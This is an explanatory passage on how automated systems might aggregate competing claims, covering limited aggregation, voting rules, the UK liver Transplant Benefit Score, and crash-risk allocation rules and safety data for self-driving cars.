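Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tries to accommodate both judgements. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, adds up only those claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. A claim is strong enough if the person who holds it could permissibly put it ahead of that competing claim. For example, someone may save themselves from paralysis rather than save a stranger's life, but may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

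A program needs a number in place of this test. With a ratio r, the rule for choosing between two groups could run as follows:

1. Give each person a claim whose strength is the amount that person would gain from help. (Voorhoeve also strengthens the claims of people who are worse off.)
2. For each claim, find the strongest claim on the other side.
3. Discard the claim if it is weaker than r times that strongest claim.
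4. Add up the remaining claims on each side and help the side with the larger total.

Suppose that a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, from severe impairment 25, and from mild impairment 6, and that r is 0.2.

| Choice | Claims discarded | Totals | Whom the program helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 facing death or 10 facing severe impairment | None | 100 and 250 | The ten |
| 10 facing severe or 100 facing mild impairment | None | 250 and 600 | The hundred |
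| 1 facing death or 100 facing mild impairment | The hundred mild ones | 100 and 0 | The one |

Under this rule, the ambulances would keep their priority. A driver who waits an extra 5 seconds a day loses only about 20 hours over 40 years, which is far too little to count against a death, however many drivers there are.

### Choices that run in a circle

The three choices in the table form a cycle, as Efron's dice do. The program chooses the ten over the one, the hundred over the ten, and the one over the hundred. No objective function could reproduce these choices, because it would have to score the hundred above the ten and the ten above the one, but also the one above the hundred. A designer therefore can't implement Voorhoeve's rule by adjusting the weights in a program that maximises a total.

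The program's choice also depends on which options are available. If it can help any one of the three groups, it discards the mild claims because the dying person is present, and it helps the ten. If another crew then rescues the dying person, the program switches to the hundred, although it was never going to help the dying person itself.

Tomlin doesn't find this very troubling, because he doubts that "ought to be chosen over" should be transitive. He gives an example in which even a utilitarian's choices form a cycle. You have to give some good to one of three candidates. Counting only the happiness of bystanders, A is the best choice, then B, then C, but C would be desperately unhappy to lose to A in particular. A utilitarian would choose A over B and B over C, but C over A. Utilitarians can explain the cycle by saying that giving the good to A is a different option when C is the one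 who loses. Voorhoeve similarly replies that letting somebody go without help is a different option when the reason is that another person would otherwise die.

Privitera (2017) argues that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems caused by this cyclic pattern. Even if his solution works, a designer would need to give the program all its options at once, since the order of pairwise comparisons could decide the answer, as it could with the dice. His solution also covers only what to choose, whereas Larry Temkin uses limited aggregation to judge which outcomes are better. A cycle would then mean that each of the three outcomes is worse than one of the others, which is much harder to accept.

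### Groups with mixed claims

Tomlin's own objection is that Voorhoeve's rule is ambiguous when people in one group have claims of different strengths. The "strongest competing claim" could mean the strongest claim on the other side, as in the program above, or the strongest on either side. He shows that both readings give wrong results, and the same numbers can illustrate this.

Under the program's reading, ten people facing severe impairment outweigh one person facing death, by 250 to 100. If 30 people facing mild impairment join each side, only those on the dying person's side count. They compete only with severe impairments, whereas the other 30 compete with a death. The program now saves the dying person, by 280 to 250, even though both sides gained the same claims.

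On the other reading, 50 people facing mild impairment outweigh ten facing severe impairment, by 300 to 250. If a person facing death joins the 50, their mild claims no longer count alongside hers. The larger group's total then falls to 100, so adding a person whose life the program could save makes it help the ten instead.

Rüger proposes a simpler rule to avoid both results. The rule is to help a person who has far more at stake than anybody on the other side, and otherwise to add up every claim, however small. With the same ratio, the program would first check whether the strongest claim on one side is more than five times as strong as the strongest on the other. It would help the ten in Tomlin's first case, and the 50 and the dying person in the second.

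This rule also has drawbacks. The program saves Ann from death rather than spare 50 people a mild impairment. But if one person facing severe impairment joins each side, nobody has five times as much at stake as each person on the other side, so the program adds up all the claims and lets Ann die, by 325 to 125. Rüger accepts this because somebody with a claim close to Ann's is now on the other side. It is harder to accept the result when the choice is between saving two people from death and saving one person from death while curing many sore throats. Rüger's rule favours the second option if there are enough sore throats. Since a death on one side matches a death on the other, this comes very close to letting sore throats outweigh a life, which limited aggregation was supposed to prevent.

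*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* treats an objection from Joe Horton as the biggest problem for such views. Horton argues that every version either changes its answer when equal claims join both sides or can reverse its answers when separate choices are combined. Suppose a clinic makes two choices, one in each of two towns:

- **In the first town**, it can save Ann or help 50 people facing mild impairment. Rüger's rule tells it to save Ann.
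- **In the second town**, it can help two people, one facing severe and one facing mild impairment, or a third person facing severe impairment. It helps the two.

If the clinic must instead choose between a route that reaches Ann and the two, with a total of 131, and a route that reaches everybody else, with a total of 325, it takes the second route.

Rüger replies that this is central to limited aggregation, because on such views the force of a claim depends on the claims around it. That position is consistent, but it means that whether Ann lives can depend on how an engineer groups the decisions. Full aggregation doesn't have this problem, since the combined total is the sum of the separate totals.

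### Counting opinions instead of welfare

A designer who can't find a satisfactory way to add up welfare may prefer to let people vote on what the machine should do. Voting is also a kind of aggregation, but it adds up people's opinions about what should be done instead of their welfare. In the transmitter room, a sum of welfare would count each viewer's loss from missing part of the match, but the viewers might still vote overwhelmingly to free Jones. A vote on crash settings would leave out a baby in the car, who has welfare at stake but no opinion, and would include people who never go near the road and have little at stake.

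Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, examine how a machine could combine such opinions. They build on a method that Noothigattu and colleagues introduced in 2018, which has four steps:

1. Ask voters to compare pairs of options.
2. Use each voter's answers to build a model of that voter's preferences.
3. Combine these into one model that approximates the preferences of all the voters, including over options that nobody has compared.
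4. When the machine faces a particular choice, use the model to predict how voters would rank the available options, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

The last step depends on what makes one option better than another for the group. An option could win because a majority prefers it to each alternative, or because it ranks higher overall. In an example that Fioravanti and colleagues borrow, these criteria produce different winners. Here the options are relabelled as choices for a car whose brakes have failed, and the weights are shown as 11 voters.

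| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stay in lane | Hit barrier | Mount verge |
| 2 | Hit barrier | Stay in lane | Mount verge |
| 3 | Hit barrier | Mount verge | Stay in lane |
| 2 | Mount verge | Stay in lane | Hit barrier |

Staying in lane beats each of the other options by six votes to five. But more voters rank hitting the barrier first (five, against four for staying in lane), and more put it in their top two (nine, against eight). A rule that gives more points for higher positions would therefore send the car into the barrier.

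Majority voting can also produce cycles, so it doesn't avoid the difficulty that limited aggregation has with welfare. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that the cycles disappear under certain statistical models of preference, including one in which each option's appeal varies independently according to a normal distribution. Both criteria then choose the same option, many well-known voting rules agree with them, and removing a losing option doesn't change the result.

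This is useful for a designer who has to justify a decision, but the agreement comes from the model, which puts the options in a single order by giving each one an average appeal. If real voters disagree as the 11 voters above do, the model averages out their disagreement before the vote.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's judgements moves the moral choice elsewhere without removing it. Somebody still has to decide who may vote, how to collect and weigh the answers, and which voting rule to use. In the example above, the choice of voting rule determines what the car hits. Somebody also has to decide which matters shouldn't go to a vote at all, such as what a person's own phone should block. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting, but they want designers to state these choices openly and let people challenge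 them, since they can be hard to see in a trained model.

A designer could also ask people how to combine the benefits. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, gave American participants three equal groups and several proposals for cutting the cost of a medical visit. One proposal saves the groups $1, $101 and $101, and another saves each of them $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), while the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). In a set of cases where adding and multiplying favoured different proposals, 54 per cent of answers matched the product and 17 per cent matched the sum. When participants had charts to help them, 67 to 76 per cent of answers matched the product.

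The participants were choosing a compromise between groups that would all gain something, so their answers don't settle whether small gains can outweigh a death. Multiplying the benefits is still a form of aggregation, because it ranks options exactly as adding their logarithms would. The participants also disagreed, so a designer who wanted to follow them would still have to choose a rule for combining their answers.

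## Who gets the benefits and who bears the risks

Two policies with the same total benefit can help quite different people, and the policy with the highest total can leave out the same group every time. Since 2018, Britain has used a rule close to pure maximising to allocate livers for transplant. For each available liver, the rule ranks most adults on the waiting list by how much they would gain from it.

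### The Transplant Benefit Score

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, used to offer each liver to a transplant centre based on the donor's location, and the centre chose a patient by estimated need. Under the National Liver Offering Scheme, it offers each liver to a named patient anywhere in the country. NHS Blood and Transplant expects the change to produce more years of life from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list (*National Liver Offering Scheme*).

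The scheme covers only livers donated after brain death, about half of the total, according to the charity British Liver Trust. When a donor died because their heart stopped, the closest transplant centre still chooses the patient. Children, people whose liver has suddenly failed and people who need several organs go on separate lists.

For each liver, the software takes every eligible patient through the same steps:

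1. Predict how many days of the next five years the patient would live without a transplant, from blood tests, age and other details.
2. Predict how many of those days the patient would live with this particular liver, using facts about the donor as well.
3. Subtract the days without a transplant from the days with one. The difference is the Transplant Benefit Score.
4. Put the patient with the highest score first in line.

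Both predictions come from survival curves, which give the chance that a patient is still alive on each future day. Adding up those chances gives the expected number of days lived, so

score = Σ [P(alive on day t with this liver) − P(alive on day t without a transplant)],

where t runs from 1 to 1,826, the number of days in five years.

The designers considered two other goals. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, and ranking by utility puts first the patients expected to live longest after the operation. An example with three invented patients shows how these goals can produce different rankings.

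| Patient | Days lived without a transplant | Days lived with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 900 | 800 |
| Y | 500 | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| Z | 1,400 | 1,750 | 350 |

X has the greatest need, Z would live longest with the liver, and Y would gain the most from it.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, compared the three rankings by simulation. They used the national registry to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who would have received the livers under each ranking, using a separate group of patients whose data had not been used to build either model. Ranking by benefit did best on deaths on the list and years of life. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* likewise reports that, compared with the old allocation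 by centre, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the most years of life. Such a simulation has to estimate how patients would have fared with livers they never received, so its results can be no more accurate than its survival models.

### Five years or a lifetime

After the scheme began, the allocation of livers shifted from younger patients to older ones. Death rates on the waiting list evened out across ages, and short-term deaths on the list fell.

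The score gives older patients much higher priority. Among 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease at Edinburgh's transplant unit, the median score was 1,317 days for those aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were equally ill by the standard British measure of liver disease. The calculation combined the patients' ages and blood tests with synthetic data. Nearly all the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which had a median of 263 days in the older group and 861 in the younger. Median predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 days in the older group and 1,573 in the younger.

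Those last two figures could hardly have differed much, because the count stops at five years and doctors expect everyone on the list to live at least that long after the operation. Any years of life a 30-year-old gains in her forties and fifties add nothing to her score.

| | Years lived without a transplant | Years lived with one | Gain within 5 years | Gain within 10 years | Lifetime gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
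| Patient aged 66 | 0.5 | 12 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Patient aged 30 | 2.5 | 35 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 32.5 |

The older patient comes first with a horizon of either five or ten years. The younger one would come first only with a horizon of more than 14 years, and a forecast that long has to rely on people who had their operations well over a decade ago, when surgery and drugs were different.

A lifetime horizon also has a fault, because it treats the choice as if there were only one liver. The 66-year-old will die in six months without a transplant, while the 30-year-old can wait two and a half years. If a second suitable liver becomes available after a year, giving the first to the older patient saves both, while giving it to the younger patient saves only her. The five-year score partly allows for this by favouring people who can't wait, but it doesn't reserve the second liver for the younger patient.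 If people in their sixties keep joining the list with higher scores, she stays behind them until she is also close to death.

### Results, complaints and a review

Allen and colleagues report that in the first two years, NHS Blood and Transplant used the score to offer 68 per cent of the livers from brain-dead donors. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, survival measured from joining the list improved, and survival after a transplant did not worsen.

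The later figures are harder to interpret. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which runs to September 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the share has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year. Within two years of joining, it was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme and has been 9 to 14 per cent since. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. These figures do not come from a trial, and the period includes the pandemic, when the agency suspended offers to named patients for over three months.

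In September 2019 the agency also accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver program while updating its kidney and pancreas schemes. The change affected how many patients appeared as named candidates and stayed in place for eight days.

Seven patient organisations set out their complaints in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in young adults. The organisations accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but objected that the five-year limit underestimates what younger people gain, that the calculation is opaque, and that it leaves out quality of life. One patient, who received a transplant at 39, had waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second. Five-year survival is a proxy outcome, much as cost was for the care-management software,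 and it counts housebound years the same as healthy ones.

Defenders of the score can argue that ranking by need alone can give livers to patients who gain less life from them, because the sickest patients may not live as long after a transplant. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* makes a similar argument from American data. Patients with liver cancer lived longer with a transplant, but patients without cancer would probably have gained more from the same livers. The paper also argues that ranking by benefit is closer to how doctors reason.

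The official review nevertheless moved towards need. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the September 2025 draft, the reviewers recommended a needs-based score with quality-of-life measures and more clinical factors, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. They also wanted an appeals process and a tool for working out a patient's score. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a paper from July 2026, suggests that the existing score was still in use then. A needs-based score would gain fewer predicted years of life, but patients could follow the ranking and younger patients may find it fairer. The number of years lost depends on weights that the reviewers' successors still have to choose.

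### A coin toss between equal claims

The liver scheme already leaves one decision to chance. Some people need a transplant for conditions that make life miserable without much affecting predicted survival, such as itching so severe that they can't sleep. The scheme puts these patients on a separate, smaller list and ranks them by waiting time. The software decides which list gets a liver by a random draw that gives the main list a nine in ten chance. Over the scheme's first ninety months, excluding the first wave of the pandemic, 491 of 4,910 livers went to the smaller list.

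An expected-value rule gives no reason to hold a lottery between two people with equal claims. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same score and both need the one available liver. The hospital could toss a coin, or it could give the liver to Ann because her name comes first in the alphabet. If saving either person is worth 1, the toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as choosing Ann. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case to object to Harsanyi's theorem. He thought the toss was strictly better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Diamond accepted the axioms of expected utility for one person's choices but not for society's, because he thought society also has reason to care about how it reaches an outcome.

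One reply, close to Harsanyi's own view, is that lotteries are useful only because they stop officials from favouring their friends and reassure people who fear favouritism. On this view, alphabetical order would be just as good if it prevented corruption equally well. Many people will still feel that Bob has a complaint, because under this rule a patient called Zoe would lose almost every tie she was ever in.

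John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), includes the unfairness in the description of the outcome, so "Bob dies after a fair draw" is a less bad result than "Bob dies without having had a chance". If being passed over without a chance lowers the outcome's value by 0.1, choosing Ann outright is worth 0.9 and the toss is worth 1, so an expected-value rule selects the toss. This is the same repair as redescribing "money" as "money by fraud", and it carries the same risk. If a designer may add any feature of the procedure to the outcome, the axioms no longer rule out much.

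A more radical reply gives up the axiom. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed in 1992 that society should rank policies by a formula that can reward evenly spread prospects. A simple version adds the two people's chances and then a bonus for their product:

W = p_A + p_B + k · p_A · p_B.

With k = 0.4, choosing Ann scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and the toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1.1. But once the coin lands in Ann's favour, her chance is 1 and Bob's is 0, so tossing again scores higher than choosing her, and the same problem recurs after every toss. Mark Machina argued in 1989 that whoever applies the rule should remember the first toss and count it as Bob's chance. People do this without thinking, but a path planner that recalculates from scratch several times a second does not, so its programmer would have to store the result of the draw.

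Scores can be as high as 1,826, so exact ties are rare, but near ties are common and the predictions are rough. Choosing by coin toss between patients with scores of 1,210 and 1,200 loses five predicted days on average, far less than the likely error in either score.

### Three rules for one table of risks

Lotteries help when people's claims are about equal. An automated car's possible paths usually differ in both total risk and who bears it. Three rules are commonly used to compare them.

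The sum rule chooses the option with the lowest total risk. Priority weighting gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. A simple version for risks squares each person's risk before adding, so cutting a person's risk from 9 to 8 counts for 17, while cutting it from 2 to 1 counts for 3. Maximin chooses the option whose worst-off person does best, which here means the option where the highest individual risk is lowest. The risks below are invented, and each is a person's chance of death out of ten thousand.

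| Path | Cyclist | Passenger | Pedestrian | Sum | Sum of squares | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 1 | 1 | **11** | 83 | 9 |
| Middle | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | **56** | 6 |
| Right | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | **5** |

Each rule gives a different path. The sum rule allows a high risk to the cyclist because everyone else is nearly safe. Maximin gives the path on the right, although moving there from the middle path lowers the cyclist's risk by one and raises the other two people's risks by a total of four. Squaring the risks gives a path in between, but the power of two is arbitrary. A power close to 1 would give the same path as the sum rule, and a power of 6 would give the same path as maximin.

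These results depend on applying the rules to people's prospects before anything has happened. If a designer weights outcomes instead, and the only outcomes are death and no harm, every death gets the same weight, so priority weighting ranks the paths exactly as the sum rule does. Maximin applied to outcomes minimises the chance that anybody dies, which for small independent risks nearly equals the sum of those risks. A designer who wants to keep the cyclist from bearing most of the risk therefore has to treat a high risk as a burden in itself, even in the many cases where she is not harmed.

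Sometimes all three rules favour the same action, even though another would be safer for the car's own occupant. Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* describes a small car stopped across a country road, with a driver and a passenger inside, while an automated SUV approaches too fast to stop. If the SUV keeps going, it will almost certainly kill the passenger. If it swerves into a wall, its own occupant has a 30 per cent risk of serious injury and a 2 per cent risk of death. If it swerves across the other lane, its occupant will probably be unhurt, but there is a 70 per cent chance that an oncoming truck will hit the small car and, if so, a 90 per cent chance that both people inside will die. Crossing the lane therefore gives 0.7 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.26 expected deaths, against 0.02 for the wall. Judged by the risk of death, the wall is the right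 choice under all three rules, but a car built to protect its occupant would cross the lane.

Berkey worries that if automated vehicles are expensive at first and favour their occupants, richer people will shift risk onto people who still drive ordinary cars. He thinks that a company must not be the first to sell a car of this kind, but that if one does, its competitors are probably permitted to follow. Much then depends on the first company's conscience, which seems a reason to put the rule into law.

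### The worst-off person in a collision

Derek Leben defended maximin for such cases in *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). His algorithm estimates each person's chance of survival under each action the car could take, then chooses the action whose lowest chance is highest. If actions tie, it compares the next-lowest chances, and so on. This tie-break lets the algorithm take the number of people into account in simple cases. If the car must kill either one person or five, the lowest chance of survival is zero both ways, but the second-lowest is zero only if it kills the five, so the car hits the one.

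Leben bases the rule on Rawls's original position, an imagined agreement between people who don't know which place in society they will occupy. He argues that someone who might turn out to be any of the people in a crash would want the worst position to be as good as possible. The rule can also be defended to the person who ends up with the lowest chance of survival, because under any other action somebody would have had a chance at least as low.

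A central objection in Geoff Keeling's reply, *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), is that the algorithm gives too much weight to whoever is worst off. In an invented example, one action gives a pedestrian a 10 per cent chance of survival, and five other people are certain to live. Another gives the pedestrian an 11 per cent chance and each of the five a 12 per cent chance. Leben's rule chooses the second action because its lowest chance of survival is 11 per cent rather than 10. That action saves 0.71 people on average, while the first would save 5.1.

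The sum rule avoids this result, and so does priority weighting unless the weights are extreme. Leben could add a clause to ignore tiny differences in the lowest chance of survival, but he would then need a threshold, and whether a difference fell just above or just below it would decide who lives.

The argument from the original position also has a gap. Rawls thought maximin made sense there because the parties have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above a decent minimum, and face alternatives with intolerable results. But a collision algorithm works from probabilities, and a pedestrian who might be any of six people cares a great deal about raising her chance of survival above 11 per cent. If she is equally likely to be any of them, self-interest leads her to choose the best average chance of survival, as in the earlier argument from acceptance in advance. Rawls also said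 he did not intend maximin for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

### Several principles in one planner

The trajectory planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 combines the sum rule with a concern for equality and a relative of maximin. It does this by penalising average risk, unequal risks and the worst possible harm.

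The weights then decide how much each principle matters. In a simplified version, a path's cost is the average risk plus w times the average difference between each pair of people. For the three paths in the table, this gives

- left: 3.67 + 5.33w
- middle: 4 + 2.67w
- right: 5

The car takes the left path if w is below 1/8, the middle path if w is between 1/8 and 3/8, and the right path if w is above 3/8. An engineer who changes w from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore switches the car from the left path, which the sum rule selects, to the right path, which maximin selects, without changing any other code.

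A penalty on differences can also make people worse off for nobody's benefit. Suppose the cyclist's risk is 5 and the other two people's risks are 1 each. With w = 1, the cost is 2.33 + 2.67 = 5, the same as when all three risks are 5. If w were any larger, the planner would raise two people's risks fivefold to match the cyclist's. Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection to equality, and it is a main reason some philosophers prefer priority weighting, which never counts a change as an improvement if it harms some people and benefits nobody.

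Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a selfish version that counted only the car's own risk. Relative to that version, the planner shifted risk from other road users to the car's occupants, as its cost terms were designed to do. It had not yet been tested on real roads, and the group, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to try it on a research vehicle. Tolksdorf and colleagues later found a shift in the same direction in simulations. Across a whole fleet, such shifts can transfer risk from one group of road users to another even while total risk falls.

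### People who create the danger

None of the three rules depends on how the danger arose. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that this often matters more than the total. In one of his cases, three young men race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can't stop. She can hit the three, or steer onto the footpath and hit a man walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer into him, even though doing so would save two lives on balance.

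In a second case, a man driving a car has the same choice between one pedestrian and three marathon runners. The runners reasonably believe the road is closed to traffic, but a misleading sign has sent them the wrong way. Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the pedestrian. The runners caused the danger just as the racers did, but they had no way of knowing it.

Kauppinen holds people responsible if they acted voluntarily, could have known that their action carried more than a negligible risk of forcing such a choice, and could have acted differently without unreasonable sacrifice. Someone who runs into the road to escape a terrorist attack is therefore excused. People who are responsible become liable, meaning that directing the harm at them doesn't wrong them. Kauppinen stresses that they need not deserve it. He argues only that if somebody has to be harmed, it is fairer to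 harm someone who took a risk than a bystander. Where nobody is liable, he would minimise harm, leaving out claims too weak to compete with the most serious ones, as Voorhoeve does.

Kauppinen's principle differs from the discount in the Munich planner. Suppose a discount multiplies the risk of each responsible person by d, and the truck would certainly kill whoever it hits. Hitting the three racers counts as a harm of 3d and hitting the pedestrian as a harm of 1, so the truck spares the pedestrian only if d is below 1/3. With ten racers, d would have to be below 1/10. Kauppinen's principle protects the pedestrian in both cases, unless the stakes are catastrophic or a special obligation applies.

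Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to the owner of the car. Jerry keeps his automated car in good order, but through freak circumstances it leaves the road and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or drive into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry chose to travel in a heavy machine that he knew might endanger somebody, while Janey took a negligible risk by lying in a park. Kauppinen allows that a human driver in Jerry's position might be permitted to save her own life, but he argues that a programmer, as a third party with no special tie to either of them, should direct the risk towards Jerry.

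Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin would object that Jerry did nothing that other owners don't do, and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that this clears Jerry of blame but not of liability. Still, he thinks that since a careful owner's liability is low, the burden ought to be shared if possible. He suggests that the car could choose its direction at random with set probabilities, such as 60% towards Jerry and 40% towards Janey (the numbers are invented), which would be a biased version of Diamond's coin toss. It would be hard to explain to Janey's family that the car had a safer option for her but the random draw selected the other, though they could hardly say that she had been given no chance.

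The larger obstacle is that the car can't distinguish the racers from the marathon runners. The human drivers can, the truck driver by the young men's appearance and the time of year, and the car driver by the runners' clothes and his knowledge of the marathon. Kauppinen thinks that present and near-future systems can't read such cues in time. He considers this one reason to restrict automated driving where cars meet many people, to be weighed against the lives that automation saves. A designer could instead use legal rules as a rough guide and treat anyone who crosses against a red light as responsible. That would wrong a small child or someone fleeing an attack, who could die because of the software's mistake.

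### The price of fairness

How much total benefit a fair rule gives up is partly a mathematical question. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis answered it for a broad class of problems in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). If the best possible total is T and the fair rule's total is F, the price of fairness is

(T − F) / T.

They assume that the most each person could possibly get is the same for everybody, and that any two options can be mixed, for instance by dividing time between them. With n people, the price of maximin is then at most

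1 − 4n / (n + 1)².

For proportional fairness, which maximises the product of people's benefits, it is at most

1 − (2√n − 1) / n.

| People | Most that maximin can cost | Most that proportional fairness can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% |

The loss of total benefit under maximin reaches its limit in the following two-person example. A carer has 12 hours to divide between Ann and Bob. An hour at Ann's home gives Ann 1 unit of benefit and Bob half a unit, because he can walk over and join in. An hour at Bob's gives Bob 1 unit and Ann nothing, because she can't leave home. Spending all 12 hours at Ann's gives her 12 units and Bob 6, for the highest possible total of 18. Under maximin, the carer spends 8 hours at Ann's and 4 at Bob's, so that each gets 8 units. The total falls to 16, a loss of 2/18, or 11.1 per cent. Proportional fairness,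 the rule that matched most of the answers in the study by Moore and colleagues, loses nothing here. It keeps all 12 hours at Ann's because the product of the two benefits is higher that way (12 × 6 = 72) than under the maximin split (8 × 8 = 64).

These are worst cases. The actual loss can be far smaller, or larger if the assumptions fail. Suppose a treatment can be divided freely, and a full course would give Ann 100 units of benefit or Bob 1. Maximin gives Bob 100/101 of the treatment so that each gets about 0.99 units. The total is then about 1.98, compared with 100 if Ann had the full course. A 98 per cent loss is hard to justify as fairness, and most defenders of maximin would want to treat Bob's claim as already met.

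The details of a fair rule can matter as much as the choice to have one. In a 2013 study of American kidney allocation, Bertsimas and colleagues designed a points system to meet the fairness requirements of a policy then under discussion. In simulation, their system gained 8 per cent more years of life than that policy.

The size of the trade-off also depends on whether the designer counts deaths or survivors. In the earlier table, maximin's path has a total risk of 15 in ten thousand and the sum rule's path has 11, so fairness to the cyclist raises expected deaths by 36 per cent. The expected number of survivors falls from 2.9989 to 2.9985, or about 0.01 per cent. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise either percentage.

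## Judging self-driving fleets by total harm

A licensing authority has to decide whether a whole fleet may use the roads, usually by judging whether it would cause less harm than the human driving it replaces. Germany's Ethics Commission made this a condition of licensing in 2017. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes the Commission's rule 2, under which a licence is unjustifiable unless automated driving "promises to produce at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The Commission called this a positive balance of risks, and engineers now call it a positive risk balance. Under rule 3, if the balance is positive, risks that no available technology could remove may be acceptable.

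Requiring a positive risk balance is less strict than requiring the best outcome. The test compares a fleet only with human drivers, so a fleet can pass even if a safer one is available or would be ready in a year.

### The argument for deploying early

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, makes the best-known case for accepting a small improvement in safety. Kalra and Groves compared allowing automated cars on sale once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They tested these policies under many assumptions about how fast people would buy the cars and how fast the cars would improve. The early policy nearly always saved more lives, in some scenarios over half a million more.

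Suppose that human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and that automated cars would do a tenth of all driving. If those cars were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, they would save 400 lives a year. If a regulator waited ten years for better cars, 4,000 more people would die, and the better cars would arrive no sooner. They might arrive later, because developers learn from driving on real roads.

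The early policy can cause more harm than waiting in two ways. Cars that seem 10 per cent safer than human drivers may actually be more dangerous, or early crashes may turn the public against the technology and delay the better cars. The second has some precedent. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that those two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes.

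### The record so far

Most of the evidence on driverless cars comes from one company, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024.

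| Analysis | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | Crash that people would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–76%) |

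The intervals depend only on the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rate as exact. They account for chance variation in that number but not for errors in the comparison, which could be larger. The first interval is wide because it is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

The IIHS researchers had to make the two sets of crashes comparable. Federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers often fail to report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and decided whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They judged that 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving automated cars met this standard. Carrier Management (2026) gives the count for driverless Waymo cars as 64. The judgement is subjective, but Waymo would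 have needed about 200 such crashes to match the human rate, so a few disputed cases could not reverse the result.

The IIHS study assessed the crashes independently of Waymo but used the company's mileage figures. It is a preprint, submitted to a journal but not yet published. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, notes that as of December 2025 only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis of its crash rate. The IIHS results support a claim about Waymo's cars in certain cities, but a regulator can't apply them to another company's software.

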